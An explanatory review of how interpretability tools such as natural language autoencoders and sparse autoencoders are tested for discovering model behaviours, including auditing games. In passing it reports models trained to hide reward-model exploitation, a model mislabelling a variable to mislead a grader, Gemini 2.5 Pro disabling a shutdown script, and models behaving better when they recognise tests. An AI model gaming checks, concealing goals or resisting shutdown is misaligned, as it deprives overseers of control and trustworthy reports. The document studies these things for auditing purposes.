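Suppose a language model receives "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that leads there. The finished couplet fits either account, though the fact that the model outputs one token at a time might suggest that it improvised.

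Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance when writing poetry. At the end of a poem's first line, the model's activations already represented possible rhymes for the second, such as "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break also pointed to "rabbit".

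They changed the rabbit in this description to a mouse, which altered only the activation at the line break. When the edit worked, the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of these lines were clumsy, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit often failed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or may matter most at a layer that the NLA doesn't read.

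A researcher could have found this by testing a list of hypotheses. Asking whether the model chooses the rhyme before it starts the line requires no special tool, and a probe at the line break could begin to answer the question.

By contrast, it was obvious without any tool that an early Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In the Russian example, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any plausible clue, which made the researchers suspect a problem in training. They guessed that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to answer some English prompts in Russian, and might become sensitive to faint signs of a user's "real" language.

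The team later found training data that matched this description. This confirmed the description better than more readings of the activations would have, because the training data exist independently of the NLA. A more direct test of the cause would be to remove the faulty pairs, retrain the model and check whether the switching stopped.

The NLA accounts for only part of the finding, since the researchers themselves connected its descriptions to the training data. An engineer who saw Russian answers to English prompts might have searched the data for mismatched languages straight away.

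### Guessing the cause without the tool

Supporters of tools like the NLA often recommend them for generating hypotheses, because their output isn't reliable enough to settle a question. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses in four of the NLA case studies had needed the tool at all. The test appears in an appendix to their paper on CHIVE, the pipeline that investigates behaviours by editing prompts. Three of the four authors had also worked on the NLA paper, so they knew the method well.

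They wrote a description of each behaviour that left out the cause. They then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, ten times each, for their five best explanations. Another model compared these guesses with the cause the NLA paper had reported. The table shows how many of the ten attempts named that cause.

| Behaviour | Reported cause | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: top three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: top three |
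|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in another language | Translated prompts paired with untranslated answers | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignores a tool's wrong result | Had already worked out the answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Completes a rhyme | Plans the last word in advance | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Keeps stating a wrong answer after reasoning correctly | Had memorised the problem with a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

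In every case, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the claim that the NLA found things nobody would have thought of. Even for the replies in other languages, a model given only the symptom often suggested the faulty training data.

The test is small, and several of its features probably made guessing easier. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the details they chose may have given hints. The two models also scored very differently on replies in another language, and with ten attempts, a score of six is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 80%. Both models finished training before the NLA paper appeared, so they can't have memorised it, but their training data may have included the rhyme experiment, which Lindsey and colleagues had published earlier.

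Proposing a cause is also much easier than knowing that it is right. An attempt that ranks the correct explanation third has ranked two others above it, with no way to tell which is correct. Some of these explanations are hard to test by editing a prompt. It isn't obvious what change to the carrot couplet would distinguish planning from improvising, but editing the activation at the line break addresses the question directly. Access to the internals may therefore have been more useful for checking explanations than for thinking of them, which is nearly the reverse of the usual advice about NLAs.

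Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could find an approximately correct explanation for nearly any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses, but four well-known cases can't establish this. The estimate also applies only once someone has noticed the behaviour. The haemoglobin classifier, for example, returned a probability for each photograph, and no single output would have prompted anyone to ask about eyeliner. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can help generate hypotheses in other settings, such as scanning many transcripts for anything unusual.

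Other findings fall between these extremes. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to "True". The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead the grader. Karvonen and colleagues would not count this as a new hypothesis, since auditors already suspect models of reasoning about their rewards. The NLA may still have helped the auditors decide where to look.

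### Recording a list first

Hindsight can mislead critics as well as the researchers who report a finding. Karvonen and colleagues already knew the four causes when they remarked that none is very surprising "in retrospect", and their guessing test is an attempt to get around that problem.

Publication also distorts the picture, because papers tend to feature the findings that made sense. Lang and colleagues say that their experts could not interpret some of the attributes StylEx produced, and the examples in their main table are a sample. To judge how productive a method is, a reader would need to know how many candidates it produced, how many of them people could understand, and how many passed a test.

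Specialists and a language model could remove much of the uncertainty by each listing the properties they would test before anyone runs the tool. They would work from a description by someone who doesn't know the cause. The lists would need a fixed length, because a list of several hundred guesses will include almost anything. The researchers could then run the tool, test its new candidates and the listed ones in the same way, and count the confirmed properties that only the tool had proposed. For the haemoglobin classifier, this would show whether an eye doctor asked for 20 possible shortcuts would have included make-up.

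## Controlled comparisons on known concepts, planted behaviours and natural behaviours

A case study can show that a tool led researchers to an answer, but not whether they would have found it without the tool. In a controlled comparison, one investigator uses the tool and another attempts the same task without it. The difference between their results is the tool's *uplift*. Researchers have run such comparisons on concepts named beforehand, behaviours planted in a model, and odd behaviours that nobody intended.

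### Named concepts

A probe that detects whether a name belongs to a basketball player usually reads a language model's activations, but it can instead read the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If the SAE has separated the model's concepts cleanly, the SAE probe could rely on one or two relevant features, so it might need fewer training examples and be less affected by mislabelled ones.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B with probes on SAE features for the same model. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, including the basketball one and another about whether a tweet is happy. They also tried small datasets, unbalanced ones and ones with wrong labels. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, the SAE features added no predictive power in any of these settings.

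In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, including a linear probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. The team also tested steering, which means making a model's responses include a concept. For example, when a user asks where to go today, the response has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge while staying fluent and relevant. The SAE method finds the feature that best predicts the concept and amplifies it. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better, and so did fine-tuning the model on responses that contained it.

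Peng and colleagues suggest simple reasons for both results. An SAE calculates its features from the activation, so the features can't contain information that the activation lacks, and the SAE loses some of the activation's information. As for steering, developers train language models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction to follow.

The steering result may partly reflect how Wu's team chose the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, and SAEs then scored close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. This shows that SAEs contain better steering directions than the ones Wu's team used. But finding them required supervision, which SAEs were largely meant to avoid.

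### Concepts nobody has named yet

Peng and colleagues argue that these evaluations test the wrong use of SAEs. Every task above begins with a concept that someone has already named. In their view, SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, because few other methods can produce a list of candidates.

One of their two main examples is a method by Rajiv Movva and colleagues for finding out which properties of a text predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets it out in three steps:

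1. An SAE turns a numerical summary of each text into a set of features, most of them zero.
2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model describes what each selected feature responds to.

Each description is a hypothesis about what attracts readers. An earlier study of headlines tested whether negative wording increases engagement, but this method doesn't require researchers to choose a property first. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) cites several other uses of SAEs to generate hypotheses in social science, and argues for testing hypotheses on the same large scale as generating them. Scale matters because if 4,000 features are unrelated to clicks, about 200 will still pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance.

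This work supports the claim that SAEs can propose concepts, but the concepts explain human readers, not a neural network. The other main example, the set of case studies by Lindsey and colleagues, does concern a network. However, those studies weren't designed to compare their features with other ways of getting the same ideas. In the case of planned rhymes, language models given only a description of the behaviour often guessed that the model plans ahead. The results so far therefore fit the distinction between known and unknown concepts, but they don't show that SAEs are better than the alternatives at discovering how a network works.

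After Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority, researchers raised this problem in an online discussion of a similar test, in which ordinary probes detected harmful intent better than probes on SAE features. A member of the team behind the test agreed that most of the interesting uses of SAEs were in discovery. Another participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and said it was unclear whether they generate better hypotheses than black-box methods, which work without access to a model's internals and don't take a lot of resources to set up.

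Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well an SAE has separated a model's concepts. Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harmful intent might match the benchmark's only 98% of the time. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would then score lower on the benchmark, even though the 2% difference could be what a researcher most wants to know about.

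Marks also disagreed that the value of interpretability lies mainly in finding surprises, which he thought accounted for about 35% of it. He thinks more of the value comes from problems where the concept is known but nobody has data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may also rely on their gender. Marks and colleagues had removed the gender-related features from such a classifier without the gender-labelled examples that an ordinary probe would have needed. This is a use for SAEs on the "known" side of Peng and colleagues' distinction, although Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

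### A hidden motive in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can test discovery fairly with planted behaviours, because they know the answer and the investigators don't. This is called an auditing game. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a well-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and later researchers have reused its design.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its developers first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws shared by all reward models. Reward models score a model's answers during training, and they supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an investigator has to find the motive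 that connects the odd habits, not just notice a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game succeeded. The training data may explain much of their success. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning, had proved a good alternative to SAEs in this game. When Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with language-model agents, the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the fictional study. The SAE may therefore have worked mostly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

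Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could win without those documents. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, on generic text only. Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

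The improvement is therefore at least nine percentage points, though agents with the NLA still failed more than five-sixths of the time. The SAE didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model. The NLA mainly helped agents see what the odd habits had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number they found.

The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the target's training data, but not agents that could search only the earlier part. That part contained the fictional study, and agents restricted to it usually found the study almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there.

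It is also unclear where the NLA's answer came from. The researchers built the NLA from copies of the target model, which had already learned about the fictional study, and they think NLA training brought out this hidden knowledge. The activation may have represented the idea of a reward-model bias, or only the chocolate, with the NLA supplying the rest from its own weights. The answer helps an auditor in either case, but only in the first does it show what the target was representing when it wrote the recipe.

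### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either on evasive answers alone or with a stronger method (KTO) that also penalised confessions.

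The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in each condition it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The table gives its success rate with some of these tools, across all the target models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
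| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Results of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods that make a model produce text outside its usual role. They did not help when the agent had to write its own prompts, and success rates were about 35%. Success rates improved when a second model generated many varied prompts for the agent.

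Whether tools that read or edit the target's internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained it. With the weaker secrecy training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents, but it stayed at about 34% for models trained on conversations. With the stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, were among the best of these tools. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

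These averages hide some large effects. In one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The agent picked up the topics of AI governance and criticism of government from the SAE's features, and asked about them until the bias appeared. Peng and colleagues would predict this improvement, because nobody had named the concept. However, on the same model the agent succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

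Sometimes a tool provided good evidence that the agent didn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools provided misleading evidence. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. A more capable agent might handle both problems better, so these numbers depend on the agent as well as the tool.

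### Traces of narrow training

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. They had trained 20 of these themselves on documents containing false facts, such as ones about baking cakes, and other researchers had trained the remaining 13. They ran each model and its original version on the openings of 10,000 unrelated texts, then calculated the average difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

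$$\bar{\delta} = \text{average of } (h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}})$$

Suppose the differences on three texts are $(0.3, 2.1)$, $(-0.4, 1.9)$ and $(0.1, 2.0)$. The average is $(0, 2.0)$. The changes that depend on the text cancel out, leaving a shift that fine-tuning adds on every text.

This shift often reveals the subject of the training. Converting it into tokens produced words such as "culinary" for the cake model. Adding more of it to the activations made the model bring up cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An agent that received these readings and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad subject for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent without the readings, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the readings was less successful at identifying details, earning one of the top two grades out of five for only 30% of the models.

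Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the shift. If every training document is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time. To test this, they undid the shift by replacing that part of each activation with its value in the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, so in those two the shift had been hurting predictions outside the training subject. Broad training on many kinds of conversation left little or no readable trace.

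They recommend mixing in unrelated text when planting a behaviour. They found that even one unrelated document for every ten about the planted subject made the trace much weaker, although some models then learned the false facts less well. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that mixing doesn't reliably make a planted behaviour harder to identify. They mixed planted and unrelated data in equal amounts and compared how often activation oracles identified the behaviour with and without mixing. In eight comparisons, success fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in the other four.

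Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless habits in models of about a billion parameters, using seven training methods. The habits included preferring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a habit appeared about equally often, because a model that talks about submarines more often would be easier to catch. Success at detecting the habits still varied widely between training methods.

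Training a second model on the first one's responses also made a habit much harder to find. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the second models. This may be because the original training data had an unnatural style that left its own trace, while the second models learned the habit from more ordinary responses. A tool's uplift in an auditing game may therefore depend as much on how someone planted the behaviour as on the tool, a problem that natural behaviours avoid.

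### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues tested the same kinds of tools on behaviours that their CHIVE pipeline had found in ordinary models and investigated by editing prompts. A predictor, also a language model, receives one conversation and a claim about the effect of an edit. The claim might be that renaming `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` would change by at least 30 percentage points how often Gemma-3-27B misstates a function's range. The predictor outputs the probability that the claim is true.

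The researchers had already run every edit, so they knew the answers. They used CHIVE's usual limits, counting a claim as true if the behaviour's rate had moved by at least 50 points and false if it had moved by at most 15.

In one condition, the predictor had only the conversation. In the others, it could also use one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, it chose a passage and asked a question about it. With an NLA, it chose up to 32 tokens and received a description of the activation at each. With an SAE, it received labels for the 15 most active features at each chosen token.

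The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a predictor gives two true claims 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The true claim has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. These are the results for Gemma:

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
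|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools also failed to improve predictions about a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues had reason to want a better result, since they had all helped develop at least one of the tools, but nothing they tried worked. They varied the number of tool calls and tokens, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. For short conversations, they also gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token at once.

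The predictors did pay attention to the tools. In one conversation, a user pasted code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly explained the expression `*&a5` as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would respond differently without the surrounding code, which depended on whether the mistake came from that context or from a memorised association. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never recovered code. This moved the predictor to the right answer, that Gemma had memorised the association.

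In another conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the concept of famous streamers was active in Gemma, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had slightly favoured the right answer.

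Across all the claims, such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The tools generally made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

### Causes already in the prompt

To find out why the NLA didn't help, Karvonen and colleagues took 479 true claims and looked for any statement, in the descriptions given to the predictor, that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. They found one for only three claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token raised this to 1.2%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but not that one led to the other.

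Weaker hints were more common, with at least one description seeming to support the proposed link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These hints carry some information, but the predictor could already get nearly all of it from the conversation. Adding the hints to its predictions raised the score by only 0.001.

This suggests why the same tools can succeed in auditing games, where narrow fine-tuning has put something in the activations that the prompt can't account for. A model with a secret word may represent that word even when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can list the active concepts and look for one that doesn't belong. The same strategy works for the model with the hidden motive, since a request for an omelette recipe should not activate the concept of reward models.

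The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. The names `max` and `min` appear there, so it is unsurprising that Gemma represents them. The predictor needs to know whether those names, rather than something else in the prompt, cause the error, and it can't learn this from a list of what the model represents at each token.

The explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of test differ in more than where the behaviour came from. In an auditing game, the investigator has to discover the behaviour and can question the model. In the CHIVE test, the predictor already knows the behaviour and only judges one proposed cause. An experiment could separate these differences by planting a behaviour in a model and asking predictors how edits to the prompt would affect it. If the tools still did not help, the type of question would matter more than the fine-tuning.

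### How far the null result reaches

In the test, predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out edits because editing the prompt would reveal the answer and editing the activations would nearly reveal it. Their result is therefore not evidence against interventions, such as replacing one activation with another. The best possible score is also unknown, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them.

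All three tools read activations, which may not show the link between a cause and its effect. Finding that link may require the network's weights, or methods that trace how one feature influences another, such as attribution graphs. Or the activations may contain the link but current tools fail to report it, in which case better training could help.

In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and trained each to predict the other's using the same data. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did, even though it had access to its own internals. This is some indirect evidence that the useful information is hard to extract. Other researchers found a self-prediction advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, so the question is still open.

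People also don't need an interpretability tool to answer the questions in this test, because they can run the edit. They need one when no suitable edit exists, as when a model may have recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues treat their test as a stand-in for such cases, arguing that failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for questions without them. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how similar the two kinds of question are. A model's unmentioned suspicion that it is being tested might resemble a planted secret more than a misleading parameter name, since it would be in the activations but not in the conversation.

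Finally, the test measures how well a tool helps someone judge a hypothesis, while the tool's supporters mostly recommend it for generating hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues reply that language models can already guess the causes of most odd behaviours, so judging those guesses is the skill that needs to improve. Sheshadri and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that checking a hypothesis is easy and generating the right one is hard, because their agents in AuditBench often had relevant evidence and still didn't think of the right behaviour. The two groups set different problems. Karvonen and colleagues gave their models a description of one strange behaviour and asked why it happened, while the AuditBench agents had to work out what was strange about a model that could talk about anything.

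## How discovery and testing are combined

An investigator needs both discovery and testing. A search through thousands of candidates will turn up some that look important by chance, and the search alone can't distinguish these from the ones that are important.

### Why a discovered pattern needs a separate test

Suppose a researcher tests which of an SAE's 10,000 features are more active when a chatbot answers wrongly. Even if none of them is related to errors, about 500 will pass at the usual 5% level, because the test passes an unrelated feature one time in 20. A language model could write a sensible label for each one.

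The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/10{,}000 = 0.000005$. The chance that even one unrelated feature passes is then at most 5%. However, a feature with a real but modest effect will usually fail too.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass, rather than trying to prevent every false positive. It sorts the features from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature were unrelated to errors). It then finds the last position $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/10{,}000$, and passes every feature up to that point. For example, if the 200th p-value is 0.0009, it is below its limit of 0.001, so at least 200 features pass. Under standard assumptions, on average at most 5% of the features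 that pass are false positives.

Another option is to search one dataset and confirm on a second. If 500 features pass on the first dataset, the researcher needs to run only 500 tests on the second, so the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.0001. The second dataset also gives a fairer estimate of each effect's size, because the researcher picked these features for their strong results on the first. But a researcher who rewrites a label after seeing the confirmation results needs new data to test the new label.

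Testing a feature on fresh data helps rule out chance findings but not confounding. If most of the wrong answers in both datasets follow long questions, a feature that responds to length will predict errors in both, whether or not length causes them. To find out, the researcher would have to shorten some questions without making them easier, then check whether the model makes fewer errors. Several recent systems automate both the search for features and some of these checks.

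### GIFT: from altered images to a tested sentence

A counterfactual image shows what flipped a classifier's decision on one picture, and a person still has to work out what changed and whether it matters elsewhere. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, hand both jobs to other models:

1. An image generator alters many pictures until the classifier changes its decision on each.
2. A vision-language model describes the difference between each original and its altered version.
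3. A language model reads all the descriptions, together with the classifier's decisions, and proposes general rules.
4. An image editor adds the concept in each rule to pictures that lack it and removes it from pictures that have it, to see whether the decision changes.

Editing images takes more compute than checking them for a concept, so GIFT filters the concepts first. A visual question-answering model marks which images contain each concept, and GIFT drops concepts that have little statistical association with the classifier's decisions.

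GIFT then gives each remaining concept two causal scores. Suppose the editor changes 200 pictures. The decision changes as the rule predicts in 90 of them, changes the opposite way in 4, and stays the same in the rest. The first score is the share of pictures with the predicted change, $90/200 = 45\%$. The second subtracts the opposite changes, giving $86/200 = 43\%$. A gap between the scores suggests that the rule is too broad or otherwise wrong.

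Zablocki and colleagues tested GIFT on 12 classifiers that they had trained to detect a particular kind of object in computer-generated scenes, such as a purple object or a yellow rubber one. The true rule ranked first for 11 of them. For the twelfth, which detected red metal objects, the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately. A researcher combined them by hand, and the combined rule scored 62%, compared with 44% for the better of the two. GIFT missed most of the rules when the vision-language model described each image on its own instead of describing the differences between images.

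A face classifier that labels people "old" or "young" shows why the editing step matters. A receding hairline had the strongest association with "old", but adding or removing one produced the predicted change in only 5% of pictures. Glasses had a weaker association, but adding or removing them produced the predicted change in 16%. StylEx had also identified glasses as a relevant feature in a different classifier of perceived age.

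The most useful test for discovery involved a driving classifier that decides whether a car can turn right. Other researchers had deliberately trained it to answer "no" when there were vehicles on the left. People who studied its inputs and outputs didn't find this bias, and neither did methods that start from a language model's guesses, because the guesses didn't include it. Of the people shown counterfactual images, 65% found the bias. GIFT listed "dense traffic in left lane" with a score of 47%.

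This result favours starting from altered inputs over starting from guesses, but it covers only one planted bias. GIFT also gave plain "dense traffic" a slightly higher score, 53%. An editor that adds dense traffic will often put some of it in the left lane, so the two scores don't show which rule the classifier follows. Adding traffic everywhere except the left lane would distinguish the two rules.

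The editor, like the generator in the first step, may also change more than the named concept. But the two are different models, so a false rule that arises from the generator's unintended changes will pass the test only if it also holds for the editor's changes.

### SIEVE: drawing what a neuron should respond to

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to neurons in image classifiers. Its system, SIEVE, works on the layer just before the output. It first picks out selective neurons, meaning those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times their median. It then takes the 20 images that activate each neuron most, crops them to the relevant region, groups similar crops and matches each group to concepts from a fixed list.

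Each concept is verified using new pictures of it made by an image generator. The concept's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did. For one neuron, the matching step produced two concepts, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 26% and 98%, so only the second passed.

On the classifier ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method. But SIEVE discards every concept that scores below the average and then averages the rest again. Suppose four concepts have rates of 98%, 90%, 60% and 26%. Dropping the last two raises the average from 68.5% to 94%, although no description has improved. Without this verification step, SIEVE averaged 73%, which is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect's 58%. Ji and colleagues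 could measure the benefit of verification by drawing a second set of pictures for the surviving concepts and scoring those.

A correct concept can also fail if the generator produces poor images of it. On a classifier of satellite photographs, SIEVE's average fell to 75%, and the generated images differed from real aerial views in perspective and texture.

Another limitation is that the test only checks whether examples that fit the description activate the neuron. A neuron that responds to anything furry would pass for "curly dense coat", because the test doesn't include smooth-haired dogs or fur hats. A fair test also needs examples that nearly fit the description but shouldn't activate the neuron.

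### FeatureExplainer: rival labels and matched examples

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) includes such examples and divides the work between two language-model agents. The first, FeatureFinder, receives groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish ones, and looks for features that are more active in one group. It tests thousands of features at once, so it applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and also requires a minimum effect size.

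The second agent, FeatureExplainer, compares several candidate labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't, and runs them through the model. It ranks the labels on seven measures, including how well another language model can use the label to pick out the activating texts. Then it looks at where the best labels failed and writes new ones.

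One feature's first label was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After revision, all the leading labels mentioned informal French, which the first label did not include. For another feature, code and equations remained about as good an explanation as scientific writing, so the agent reported both.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. But they compared each original with four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The table covers three of their five runs and shows how often each label ranked first.

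| Model writing the labels | Features | First label | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

The first two rows are close to 20%, which is what chance would produce. The third looks worse for revision, but this is uncertain because revisions tend to resemble one another and may split the first places. The French example shows that revision can help. Measuring how often it does would require comparing only the first and last labels, on prompts that neither agent has used.

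FeatureFinder also needs someone to supply the groups of prompts, so it finds features associated with a given topic but doesn't identify which topics matter. Its ranking doesn't require that a feature affect the output, though researchers can add a test for this. In one example, the agents found a feature related to explosives, and subtracting it made a small Gemma model stop refusing a dangerous request, while the model still refused an unrelated one. This is evidence from a handful of prompts that the feature plays a causal role.

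### Task scores or understanding

Researchers disagree about how much open-ended work of this kind is worth doing. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers check their progress on a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Examples include auditing games and predicting the effect of a change to a prompt.

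They still recommend exploration, but with a time limit, and aim to know within two weeks whether a research direction is promising. When the time is up, the researcher looks for a task on which the finding makes a difference. If there isn't one, they allow one time-limited extension. They also want evidence that doesn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. For example, they would rather see that adding a vector to the activations increases a model's rate of blackmail than that a feature's top examples seem to be about being tested.

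This advice comes partly from regret. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. In hindsight, they think they learned far more by trying SAEs on actual tasks. Like Peng and colleagues, they now value SAEs mainly for discovery, and they recommend building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

They also advise trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and learned that its computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they edited the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They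 did not need to look at the activations. The result fits confusion well, though a model with a weak preference for staying on might also obey a clearer order.

Evaluating Claude Sonnet 4.5 required access to its internals, because the model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but often recognised that they were tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not find a better one.

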